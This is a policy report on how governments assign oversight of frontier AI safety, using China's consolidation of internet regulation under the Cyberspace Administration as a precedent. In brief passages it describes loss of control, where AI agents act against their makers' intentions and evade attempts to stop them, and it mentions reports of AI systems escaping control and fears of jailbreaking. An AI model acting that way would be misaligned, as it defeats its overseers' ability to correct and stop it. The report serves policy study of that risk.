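# Which Government Agency Should Oversee Frontier AI Safety: Lessons from the Consolidation of Internet Regulation

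## What it means for an agency to own frontier AI safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose abilities may create new large-scale risks. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, build them. The United States, China, Britain and the European Union are working out which government body should test these models, set limits on them and act when one proves dangerous. China has a precedent in internet regulation, where many agencies competed for control until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) became the lead agency, meaning it has the first say on matters over which other agencies also have powers.

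The words "at a given time" matter because a model that was at the frontier two years ago is ordinary now. The agency in charge must therefore keep updating which models it covers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, extra duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can change that number as hardware and methods improve.

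Officials have acted more on cyber attack than on the other risks that oversight should catch. A model that can find flaws in software helps defenders to patch them and intruders to exploit them. The main US measure, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, provides only for tests of cyber abilities. Another risk is that a model will help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon they could not otherwise build. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis of the American and Chinese agencies. Loss of control is probably the hardest of these risks to test for. It occurs when models,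 especially agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), act against their makers' intentions and get around attempts to stop them. Version 2.0 of China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, addresses it explicitly. In the United States, President Trump asked the leading companies in September 2026 to police themselves under a voluntary pact, in response to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

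### Six functions, and one model that met most of them

"Owning" safety can mean setting thresholds, testing models, deciding on release, enforcing rules, handling incidents or talking to other governments. A government can give each of these jobs to a different agency. The case of Anthropic's Fable 5, a frontier model that became a problem for US officials in mid-2026, shows how widely these jobs can be divided.

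Setting a threshold means deciding which abilities make a model dangerous enough for special treatment. For a model like Fable 5, that decision lies with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. Under the White House order, the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability, and the NSA director then determines which models count as a "covered frontier model". A public threshold might reveal what American cyber operators can do, but secrecy leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the threshold is sensible. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take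 no money from AI developers, do the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. The Federation admits that this would take time.

Testing means measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold; pre-deployment testing does this before release. Much of the US government's testing expertise is in a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its official task, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have such agreements, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft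 and xAI. However, a question about Fable 5 and nuclear weapons would go to the Energy Department, and a classified question about the model's hacking skills would go to the NSA.

Anthropic formally decides whether to release its models. Trump's June order rules out any mandatory licence, and it requires the developer's consent even for early access, which can begin up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners. Practice may be stricter than the order. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a Senate bill that would require approval before any advanced model is released, and remark that it would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

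Enforcing rules means being able to make a company comply. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department invoked export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 because it feared adversaries would jailbreak the model, meaning get around its safeguards. Commerce is CAISSI's host, the department that CAISSI sits inside and whose head it answers to. But the department's export-control side issued the order, and CAISSI has no power to issue one like it.

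Incident response is the least settled function. In June Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA that finds software flaws and coordinates the patches. The clearinghouse would help if someone used Fable 5 to find a flaw in a bank's systems, but much less if an agent built on the model escaped its operator's control. The June order doesn't make anyone responsible for handling that kind of escape.

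The Treasury has the main responsibility for talking to China, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ran the trade negotiations that led to a US-China dialogue on AI. CAISI is separately responsible for representing American interests abroad, chiefly against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

### Two yardsticks

How well an agency would do any of these jobs depends largely on its technical competence and independence. Both are easy to claim, so it helps to look for signs that outsiders can observe.

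Technical competence is an agency's own ability to test models and judge the results. It can be assessed by looking at the agency's staff, budget, computing power and access to models. The agency needs people who can design a test for an ability that no earlier model had, and it must be able to keep them when AI companies offer higher pay. Computing power matters because testing an AI agent can mean running it repeatedly for hours, and doing this on the developer's machines may show the developer what the agency is looking for. Access varies in how long before release testers get the model, and in whether they get a version without safeguards, which reveals its underlying abilities, or only the version that customers will use.

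An agency's budget is the easiest sign of ownership to check, but a poor one to rely on alone. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. Its task is to evaluate systems that cost billions to train. But its access to leading laboratories has partly made up for its small budget. Asia Society calls it the largest single pool of frontier-model testing expertise in the US government, and says it has regular contact with the laboratories, which the security agencies mostly lack.

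Independence is an overseer's ability to reach, publish and act on findings that its political superiors or the companies dislike. The signs are who appoints its head, who can remove that person and on what grounds, who controls its funding, and whether it needs permission to publish. CAISI scores badly on most of them. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the centre has had no permanent head since. In June officials reportedly told it to pause its public evaluation reports. Its web page still carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, but a critical report on a foreign rival carries the least political risk at home. The administration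 finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

An agency can be dependent in ways that its organisation chart doesn't show. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to two White House officials. By November, former officials had told ABC News of an informal request that staff report to the White House. Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings in deference to the industry. Others think that proximity to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Both could be right, in which case the move would make the agency more competent but less independent.

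### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the bodies that know how to test frontier models lack the power to act on the results, and those with the power lack the specialised capacity to test. A tester without power can only make recommendations, which a company in a hurry to release may ignore. An authority without testers has to take the developer's word or restrict a model on suspicion.

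The US half of the argument depends on CAISSI, which cannot license models or block their release, and on security agencies built for network defence and intelligence. In China, institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory can evaluate models but cannot give orders. Chinese officials and scientists set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as an answer to foreign safety institutes, but it is a network of such bodies and does no testing. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan says he was told that parts of the bureaucracy competed in 2024 to own a Chinese safety institute before the government settled on an association.

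An agency can have both expertise and authority for one risk and neither for another. The NSA has a good deal of AI expertise, as Asia Society grants, and its director has had real decision-making power since June, but its remit covers only cyber. CAC is an even weaker example of a gap between expertise and authority. It runs mandatory registration and pre-deployment testing, and Sheehan considers it the best Chinese counterpart for a conversation about testing frontier models. But CAC built those tests mainly to catch politically unwelcome content, and has widened them towards cyber attacks, psychological harm and the risks of agents only in the past two years or so. On the evidence here, the gap looks widest for biological misuse and loss of control, where no agency in either country clearly has both expertise and authority.

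Members of Congress have started proposing to put testing and regulatory power in one place. The three frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that runs evaluations and can block dangerous models.

### Who holds each function in December 2026

The Chinese entries below follow Asia Society and Sheehan, who mapped the system in mid-2026. The British entries describe the arrangement the government had built by 2025, and the European entries follow the AI Act. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs telecoms and industrial policy, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the country's economic planning agency.

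| Function | China | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | CAC, through a standards committee | NSA director, for cyber abilities | No threshold in law | Commission, under the AI Act |
| Testing models | Developers and state-linked test bodies, under CAC's rules | CAISSI; NSA for classified cyber tests; Energy Department for nuclear risks | AI Security Institute, with companies' consent | Developers; the Commission's AI Office can run its own tests |
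| Deciding on release | CAC, for services open to the public | The company; by one account the White House in practice | The company | The company; the Commission can restrict a model afterwards |
| Enforcing rules | CAC, with the Ministry of Public Security | Commerce, through export controls; no general federal law on frontier models | Existing regulators, each under its own law | AI Office |
| Handling incidents | CNCERT, an emergency centre under CAC, with bodies linked to MIIT and the police | Treasury, NSA and CISA, for software flaws | National Cyber Security Centre, for cyber attacks | AI Office, which receives companies' reports |
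| Talking to other governments | Foreign ministry, with the NDRC as a possible lead | Treasury for the China talks; State Department; CAISSI on standards | Technology department and Foreign Office | Commission |

China comes closest to having a single owner. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces CAC's control over release to a registration system that the agency created for recommendation algorithms and later adapted to generative AI. Even so, the NDRC and MIIT co-sign CAC's main AI rules, and the NDRC quietly helps coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though Sheehan cannot say how well that works.

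The American column leaves out the "Super Intelligence Force", which is hard to place. In October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the force, which answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority, so the deadline rests on the president's influence over the companies.

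A government has five plausible options for who should lead. It could choose its internet regulator, which already leads in China, at least for public services. A technology or industry ministry would suit a government that sees AI mainly as an industry to build, and Britain's AI Security Institute sits in one. The security services have classified information and hacking expertise, and in Washington, where agencies spent much of 2026 competing for control, the NSA already sets the threshold. A government could instead create a separate body with this as its only mandate (the tasks and powers that law or political leaders assign to an agency), much as the United States eventually did for nuclear reactors. Or it could leave the functions with several agencies and try to coordinate them, which is roughly what the United States does now.

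## How China's internet came under one lead regulator

For its first twenty years online, China divided control of the internet among many agencies, much as the United States now divides control of frontier AI. Consolidation (moving several agencies' powers into one, or placing one agency above the others) came in steps between 2011 and 2018. The cause of these steps is harder to establish than their dates, but it matters to any government that hopes to copy the result.

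### Many owners, 1994 to 2008

China connected to the global internet in 1994, and for some years its officials treated the network mainly as an engineering project. The telecoms ministry and the State Council, China's cabinet, built the connections and decided who could hand out domain names. A 1994 State Council regulation put the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, in charge of computer security. *Historicizing Internet Regulation in China* (Miao, Jiang and Pang, 2021) found 24 national internet policies from 1994 to 1999, and all but three dealt with infrastructure or security.

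Commercial websites complicated this division. In 2000 the State Council issued the Regulation on Internet Information Services, which required commercial sites to get a licence and other sites to register. Article 18 told the authorities for publishing, education, health, commerce, policing and state security to supervise online content, each in its own field. A ministry that licensed something offline could therefore claim the online version too, and a company with several services needed several licences. This created overlap, meaning that two or more agencies held powers over the same conduct. Later internet policies cited the regulation more often than any other as their legal basis.

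By the mid-2000s, the telecoms ministry, which became MIIT in 2008, licensed the companies that ran networks and hosted sites. The police pursued cybercrime and in 2003 launched the Golden Shield, a surveillance and filtering project. The Ministry of Culture licensed internet cafés and online entertainment, while the press regulator claimed authority over whatever counted as publishing. The State Council Information Office oversaw online news, and its internet section regularly sent websites instructions on sensitive stories. The government had created that office in 1991 to explain China to foreigners, and Bandurski, in *Ministry of Truth*, takes the decision to give it this role as a sign that officials saw the internet as something foreign. The Party's Central Propaganda Department signed few internet rules, but the press and broadcasting regulators took orders from it.

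These agencies wanted different things from the internet. Telecoms officials wanted as many people online as possible because that meant growth, while the police wanted better monitoring tools. According to Creemers (2016) in *Cyber China*, propaganda officials saw websites mostly as an extension of newspapers and television and regulated them the same way, although websites, unlike newspapers, belonged to private companies rather than the state.

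The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counts more than 20 agencies that have had some part in running China's internet since 1994, including the State Tobacco Monopoly Bureau. Chinese commentators compared this arrangement to nine dragons managing the water, meaning that so many people were in charge that nobody did the job.

### The fight over World of Warcraft

The rivalry became public in 2009 in a dispute over an online game. Chinese online game operators took in 6.8 billion yuan, about $1 billion, in the third quarter of that year. Edward Yu, the head of a Beijing research firm, said agencies cared because whoever supervises a growing field gets a bigger budget and "more administrative muscle" (McDonald, 2009, *Chinese agencies fight for control of Web game*).

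*World of Warcraft*, an American fantasy game hugely popular in China, needed a local operator. Its maker, Blizzard, moved the contract from The9 to a competitor, NetEase, and Chinese players lost access from 7 June to 31 July, according to the South China Morning Post's *A world of trouble*. NetEase then needed official permission to run the game commercially, and two agencies each believed they had the authority to grant it.

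The central office that allocates powers among ministries tried to settle the question on 17 September with a notice that made the Ministry of Culture the sole regulator of online games. The notice left the press regulator, the General Administration of Press and Publication (GAPP), to approve a game's publication before launch, and the ministry was not to repeat that review. *Jurisdiction over Online Games in China* (Chan, 2009), a law firm's note to its clients, describes how the two agencies quickly fell into dispute over these terms. The ministry took "publication" to mean games sold on disks, and so claimed sole authority over downloaded games. GAPP answered on 9 October with its own notice, which treated offering a game online as publishing and made it illegal to run one without GAPP's approval. A culture official called the new rules "surly interference".

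NetEase had meanwhile opened the game to new players on 19 September, two days after the first notice. On the evening of 2 November, GAPP accused it of "gross violations" and ordered it to stop charging players and signing up new ones. The Ministry of Culture held a press briefing the next afternoon. The Economic Observer's *World of Warcraft* (2009) reports that one official there said GAPP had overstepped its powers, and another said the State Council had made the ministry the only agency that could investigate and punish game companies. The ministry also declared NetEase's paperwork complete. A day later, according to GameSpot's *WOW row inside Chinese government intensifies*, a ministry official told a Beijing newspaper that GAPP had "clearly overstepped its authority".

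So one agency had ordered NetEase to stop, while another had assured it that it was acting legally. NetEase kept charging players and taking registrations, according to PC Invasion's *NetEase submits WoW to GAPP again*, but it also sent GAPP a new application. GAPP approved the game's first expansion in 2010, as GameSpot's *World of Warcraft expansion approved in China* reported. The next expansion needed approval from GAPP and then from the ministry, according to InformationWeek's *WoW Expansion Closer To China Approval*.

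The ministry had formally won in September, but GAPP kept its veto because nobody forced it to give it up, and a company that earned money from the game every day preferred to satisfy both agencies. The notice had divided their responsibilities using a word that each agency could define for itself, and nobody was in place to decide which definition was right. Chan expected that only the State Council or the Propaganda Department could end the conflict. The Propaganda Department eventually did so in the 2018 reforms, when it, rather than CAC, took over the press regulator's work, including game approvals.

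### MIIT's retreat over Green Dam

In the same summer, one ministry acted largely alone in ordering the use of Green Dam. On 19 May 2009 MIIT told computer makers to supply filtering software called Green Dam-Youth Escort with every personal computer sold in China from 1 July, with the stated aim of protecting children from pornography. The ministry put the order on its website only on 9 June, according to CECC's *Chinese Government Requires Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1* (2009), an account by a US government commission that monitors human rights in China. MIIT said in the order that a Party office for "ethical and cultural construction" and the Ministry of Finance had joined it in testing the software and in spending public money to make it free for everyone for a year.

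MIIT had bought the software a year earlier for 41.7 million yuan ($6.1 million) from two companies, after a tender that gave bidders ten days. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that any website a user visited could exploit flaws in the software to take control of the computer. The filter blocked obscenity and references to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Users found that it blocked pictures of Garfield, the orange cartoon cat, but allowed photographs of scantily dressed women.

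More than three quarters of respondents in polls on the big Chinese web portals opposed the software. Twenty-two foreign chambers of commerce and trade groups appealed to the premier, and the US government warned that the order might break trade rules. On 24 June the Ministry of Finance announced that it had taken no part in the purchase, which contradicted MIIT's order. MIIT backed down on the evening of 30 June, hours before the deadline, and said that some manufacturers wanted more time (Cui, Wang and Cui, 2009, *Govt delays order on porn filter software*).

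*China softens stance on Green Dam filter* (Wang, 2009) reports that in August the minister, Li Yizhong, went further and called the mandate "not thoughtful enough". Consumers could now choose whether to install the filter. Schools and internet cafés still had to install it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *China drops Green Dam web-filtering system* (2009), and Li said poorly written rules had led people to think it was ever compulsory for everyone.

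There are two compatible explanations for why the ministry lost. Chen and Zhu (2009), in *Behind the "Green Dam"*, argue that the order represented the interest of one ministry, which stood to gain credit with the leadership. They reason that if the top leaders had been behind it, the order would have come from the general office of the State Council or of the Party's Central Committee, and the Finance Ministry would have paid. McDonald (2009), in *China Web controversy highlights public role*, gives more weight to the public outcry and again quotes Yu to that effect. Chen and Zhu's evidence that the ministry was isolated is good but not perfect, since they also report that propaganda officials told the press to support the software. MIIT had some backing at the start, but no other agency was willing to share the blame once the policy became an embarrassment.

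At the time, China also had no working body for internet policy as a whole that might have stopped the plan early or defended it later. The State Council had once had a State Information Leading Group for this purpose, usually under the premier, but the government abolished the group's executive office in March 2008 (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018, *Examining China's Internet Policies through a Bibliometric Approach*).

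### Fragmented authoritarianism

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg had already described this sort of behaviour in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of decisions about energy projects. They called the system "fragmented authoritarianism" because authority is split below the top leadership. Two bodies of the same rank cannot give each other orders, and each usually controls something the other needs, such as money, permits or staff. They therefore have to bargain over policy, and if they cannot agree, the matter either goes up to a leader senior to both or gets stuck. The system is still authoritarian, since the top leaders can impose a solution whenever they choose, but they have limited time and information and so rarely do.

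The model fits both disputes of 2009 well. The Ministry of Culture and GAPP were of equal rank, so neither could overrule the other, and they argued over the reform office's notice too. MIIT could issue an order to computer makers but could not require the Finance Ministry to support it. The model also explains how companies could keep operating while agencies disagreed, as NetEase did by running its game throughout the dispute between the Ministry of Culture and GAPP.

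Lieberthal and Oksenberg's model describes how disputes reach the top but gives little idea of when the leaders will decide to reorganize the agencies. They tolerated the nine dragons for more than a decade, then began to change the arrangement in 2011, apparently more because of microblogs than because of games or filters.

### From a sub-office to a leading group, 2011 to 2014

Ethnic riots in Xinjiang in 2009 led the authorities to block Twitter and close Fanfou, a Chinese imitator. Sina Weibo soon replaced them and had more than 300 million members by early 2013. Creemers describes how the service let people who did not depend on the state shape public opinion, and how smartphone footage set off a series of scandals involving officials. In early 2011 the Arab Spring inspired calls for protest in China, and the leadership became seriously worried that social media could destabilise the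 regime. Creemers adds that domestic security departments may have encouraged this worry because it could bring them more power and money.

In May 2011 the State Council's general office set up the State Internet Information Office as a sub-office of the State Council Information Office, under the same director. It was meant to coordinate the many agencies' efforts to clean up the internet, manage online news and punish websites. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, traces the office's origins in detail. The Lowy Institute credits the restructuring to Xi Jinping, then vice president. The new office gave the propaganda system a single point of contact for online content, but it was junior to the ministries whose work it was supposed to unify.

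As Weibo kept growing, China's leaders became more uncomfortable with it. In July 2011, after a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou, distress messages and pictures spread across the country within minutes, and users went from discussing the accident to discussing how the Party governed. In 2012, during the fall of the Politburo member Bo Xilai, rumours of an attempted coup in Beijing spread the same way. Xi became Party leader that November. In 2013 he called on officials to win the "battlefield" of online opinion and said publicly that internet management was badly fragmented.

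The reorganisation came in February 2014, when the Party created a Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatization (the Party's word for spreading information technology through the economy and government). A leading group is a committee of the heads of every body with a stake in an issue, chaired by someone senior to them all. Xi chaired this one, with the premier, Li Keqiang, and the propaganda chief, Liu Yunshan, as his deputies. The State Internet Information Office became the group's secretariat. In August the State Council gave the "re-organised" office nationwide authority over online content and enforcement. The office kept its Chinese name but took a new English one, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

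From 2014, CAC was thus both a state regulator and the staff of a Party committee. The Party role was more useful in disputes with ministries, because CAC now prepared papers for Xi. CAC also took over two bureaus from MIIT that year, according to DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*, an analysis of the later reforms.

### A lead agency short of staff, 2014 to 2017

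The new regulator, CAC, tightened censorship quickly. Under its first head, the high-profile propaganda official Lu Wei, it pushed through real-name registration for internet users and a system for accrediting online journalists. It made much less progress outside content control. MERICS (2020), a German institute that studies China, pointed out that MIIT and the police were still responsible for large areas of cyber policy. The leading group met irregularly. CAC lacked money and depended on staff borrowed from the ministries it was supposed to coordinate, which probably made it cautious in dealing with them.

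The legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law in 2016 to strengthen CAC, and the law took effect in June 2017. It confirmed CAC's authority over content, made it responsible for coordinating cybersecurity work across the ministries, and gave it a role in reviewing the security of digital products and protecting critical infrastructure. The ministries kept their own powers. As coordinator, CAC could convene other agencies and plan the work, but it could not command them.

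The law did not end the rivalry. Creemers told Kuo (2023), in *In a League of Its Own*, that CAC and the Ministry of Public Security fought over data protection for years, and that few regulations came out in that time. DigiChina likewise blames CAC's feuds with MIIT and the police for delaying the rules the law needed to work. In December 2017, a report to the legislature harshly criticised how officials, and CAC in particular, had carried out the law. By then the Party's disciplinary inspectors had brought down Lu Wei, who had left CAC the year before.

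This episode weakens the case that consolidation ends turf wars. For its first four years, CAC had the formal lead and the backing of the country's most powerful patron, yet in data protection it became one more agency competing for authority.

### The 2018 upgrade

In March 2018 the Party turned the leading group into a permanent Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization, still under Xi. DigiChina considered the change substantive because leading groups usually deal with short-term problems and borrow what they need, while a commission can expect its own staff and budget. CAC, as the commission's office, stood to gain both.

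The same reform moved a large technical body, the National Computer Network and Information Security Management Center, from MIIT's management to CAC's. The centre is more or less the same organisation as CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. It watches for attacks on Chinese networks and builds tools for the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, so CAC gained engineers as well as authority. The reform plan explicitly left MIIT responsible for building telecoms networks, leading innovation in the sector and supporting the centre's own infrastructure. MIIT's provincial telecoms offices kept their structure, duties and personnel "without change".

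CAC's rank did not bring local officials into line at once. In July 2018, Facebook appeared to gain a foothold in China but lost it almost immediately, which the Lowy Institute attributes to a dispute over jurisdiction between provincial authorities and CAC. Authority is also divided between levels of government, and the March reform dealt mostly with the central government.

The legislature clarified more of the agencies' roles in 2021 by passing two laws. The Data Security Law put CAC in charge of coordinating online data security, and the Personal Information Protection Law gave it overall planning and supervision of personal information protection, an area it had fought the police over. CAC could now write rules on content, personal data and data leaving the country, and it later added AI services. It left most enforcement to its local offices, whose competence varies, but kept the biggest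 cases for itself. According to official figures cited in *How China Governs Its Internet and Plans to Export Its Model* (Mok, 2025), the authorities summoned the operators of 11,159 websites and platforms in 2024 and ordered 10,946 illegal websites to close.

### What stayed outside

Consolidation left at least three important powers elsewhere. MIIT still sets industrial standards and issues the telecoms licences that commercial websites and apps need to operate legally. The police still run the multi-level protection scheme, or graded protection, which ranks networks from one to five by the harm an attack on them would cause. Operators of networks above the lowest grade must register with the police and meet security requirements that rise with the grade. A company with a popular app therefore answers to CAC for its content and data handling, to MIIT for its licence, and to the police for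 the protection of its servers.

The third power moved away from CAC. In March 2023 the leadership created a National Data Administration under the NDRC to promote the use and trading of data, and gave it work that CAC's Party office had been doing on plans for a "digital China", smart cities and the sharing of public data. CAC kept data security. The division makes some sense because it separates promoting the use of data from policing the risks, but it also shows that the leaders did not think all digital policy belonged with CAC.

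Lee (2022), writing four years after the upgrade, still called the set of agencies a "noodle bowl". Miao and colleagues compare CAC to a conductor who sets the tone and direction while the agencies continue to manage, and fight over, their own areas. CAC is therefore the lead agency but not the sole regulator.

### Didi, or how the lead works

CAC used this lead role against the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021. At the end of June, Didi raised $4.4 billion by listing its shares in New York. CAC had asked it to wait until after a security review, but the listing needed no approval from the Chinese government, and Didi went ahead. Two days after the listing, CAC opened its first publicly announced cybersecurity review and barred Didi from registering new users. It soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's apps for illegally collecting personal data.

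In mid-July, after CAC had acted, its officials moved into Didi's offices with officials from the police, the Ministry of State Security, the ministries for transport and natural resources, the tax authority and the market regulator. Each agency had some claim to jurisdiction over Didi, which held maps, passengers' journeys and drivers' records. In 2009 agencies with such claims had held rival press briefings, but this time they arrived as one team, under a review that CAC led.

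The review procedure helps to explain the difference. CAC runs the review office, and a dozen or so other agencies are members. The review should end within about 45 days if the members agree, and otherwise goes through a longer special procedure. The commission that Xi chairs makes the final decision. The Ministry of Culture and GAPP had lacked an arbiter like this, whose rulings neither side could ignore.

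CAC also used the Didi case to expand its authority. On 10 July, eight days after it opened the review, it published a draft rule requiring companies with data on more than a million users to pass a security review before listing abroad. As DigiChina notes, the law in force when Didi listed dealt with purchases of equipment and services that might endanger networks, and it was not obvious that it covered a share sale. The draft rule would have authorised the review CAC had already opened. Twelve other agencies, including the securities regulator, signed the final version.

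The review took more than a year, although the rules in force at the start allowed about three and a half months even for contested cases. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. In July CAC fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. CAC listed many of the offences but withheld the full decision on national security grounds, and it has never explained what prompted the review. DigiChina suspects that the motive was more political than technical, and that Didi had angered the regulator by not waiting. Because the full decision is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the other six agencies disagreed, or whether disagreement prolonged the review. The Didi case is good evidence that a lead agency can act fast and keep the others in line, but poor evidence that the others improved the decision.

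### Why it happened

The consolidation has three competing explanations. The first is that the old system was paralysed because agencies blocked each other, so somebody had to take charge. The second is that the Party wanted political control over online opinion and built an agency to get it. The third is that Xi was gathering authority in every field, including the internet. Two studies that counted official documents allow a limited test of these explanations.

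Miao and colleagues gathered 358 national internet policies issued between 1994 and 2017 from 44 sources, including legal databases, regulators' websites and law journals. Two doctoral students coded each document by year, issuing agency, legal type and subject, with a high rate of agreement. The researchers then mapped which of the 71 agencies they found had signed documents together, and 102 of the 358 documents had more than one signatory. Li and colleagues collected 1,931 documents issued by 116 agencies, mostly drawn from one large legal database. They included replies to individual applications, such as a ministry's decision to license a particular company.

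| Agency | Miao and colleagues (358 documents) | Li and colleagues (1,931 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT and its predecessors | 98 | 147 |
| Ministry of Public Security | 56 | 42 |
| Press and broadcasting regulators | 51 | 36 (press), 33 (broadcasting) |
| CAC | 47 | Not among the 17 busiest |
| Business registration authority | 40 | 34 |
| NDRC | More than 15 | 40 |
| Ministry of Culture | More than 15 | 1,016 |

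The Ministry of Culture's large total in the second study consists mostly of licensing replies, and it dropped sharply after the ministry delegated approvals in 2010. How agencies rank by number of documents therefore depends on what counts as a policy. Both studies also undercount the Party. Li and colleagues found only four documents from the Propaganda Department and Miao and colleagues only seven, though the department undoubtedly mattered more than the Ministry of Education, which has 97 in the larger collection. Miao and colleagues also warn that documents show what agencies intended but are little evidence of what they carried out.

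Even so, the counts are hard to reconcile with general paralysis. The agencies issued 24 national policies in 1994–99, 154 in 2000–10 and 180 in 2011–17, so their output per year rose steadily through the years of the nine dragons. Almost 90 per cent of the documents were low-level rules and notices that a ministry could issue without going through the legislature, and only four were laws. Perhaps each agency could easily make rules for its own area but found it much harder to make rules that affected other agencies' areas. Li and colleagues' data are consistent with this, since only about 5 per cent of all possible pairs of agencies had ever issued a document together, though among the 17 busiest the figure was 60 per cent. A fight between CAC and the police did paralyse data protection, and creating CAC had not prevented it.

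Political control is the better explanation because it accounts for when the leaders acted and which agency they chose. In 2009 and 2010, just before the first step, 32 of the 49 new policies concerned online content. If the leaders had mainly wanted coordination, MIIT would have been the obvious choice, since it had issued the most rules and had the strongest ties to other agencies in Miao and colleagues' network. Instead, they built the new regulator out of a propaganda office and chose a propaganda official to lead it. CAC's early policies also fit this explanation, as 24 of the 47 it issued up to 2017 concerned content. But 14 others dealt with the digital economy and nine with cybersecurity, so its mandate was always broader than content. A desire for control also cannot explain why the 2014 attempt went further than the 2011 one, which had much the same purpose.

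The difference between those two attempts was that the 2011 office reported to a state information office and the 2014 office reported to Xi. The premier had usually headed the earlier State Information Leading Group, which by Li and colleagues' count issued just 12 internet policies. The 2018 reform upgraded the leading groups on finance, foreign affairs and general reform along with the one on cyberspace, which suggests that Xi governed this way well beyond the internet. Yet his chairmanship was not enough by itself, since CAC had it from 2014 and still could not sway the police or MIIT on data protection. CAC became a convincing lead agency after it also gained the transferred technical centre, two new laws and the backing of a permanent commission. Both document studies stop too early to measure that later change, so the case for it rests on episodes like Didi.

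This evidence suggests that China consolidated internet regulation mainly to gain political control, and that it succeeded mainly because of Xi's authority. Paralysis among regulators was a real problem in a few areas and a convenient justification in the rest. A government that wants the same result for frontier AI can copy the permanent staff, the technical centre and the statutory powers. It would find it harder to copy Xi's role in settling disputes, since the agencies under CAC gave way to a leader they could not outlast.

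## The case for the internet regulator

CAC became China's lead internet agency before chatbots took off, and it is now the main regulator of public AI services there. The case for also giving it responsibility for frontier AI safety, or for making a similar choice in another country, is mainly practical. An agency that already regulates online services has legal powers, local offices and a contact in every company, so it can start at once, while a new body would spend its first years acquiring them.

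### What the regulator brings

CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came out in July and took effect on 15 August. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. CAC's task was easier, because ministries can issue a regulation like the Interim Measures without the legislature and the AI Act covers far more. Still, a government worried about models that change every few months may care more about the speed than the reason for it.

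CAC had also practised on earlier technologies. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and deepfakes in January 2023, and Singer and Sheehan think this taught its officials which information from companies was useful and which interventions were technically feasible. Some early provisions were too vague to enforce, such as a duty on platforms to "actively transmit positive energy". According to *State, Society, and Market*, a study of Chinese AI governance, officials also reused controls they had introduced in 2005 to stop children becoming addicted to online games, later applying them to video apps and generative AI. Regulators write a narrow rule for each new use, as they did in 2026 for AI agents and AI companions. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that lawyers call this "small-incision" legislation.

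Quick rules are only useful if the regulator can correct them. CAC's April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of everything a model learned from or produced, which no developer could do. After Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, CAC issued a much softer version in July. An overseer of frontier AI would have to revise its rules regularly, since a test that was hard for last year's models may be useless for assessing this year's.

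CAC can also make companies comply. In the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI applications, it dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

### How CAC clears a chatbot

The Chinese term for the procedure, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but a company cannot legally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public until its filing goes through. Asia Society describes the procedure as the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI.

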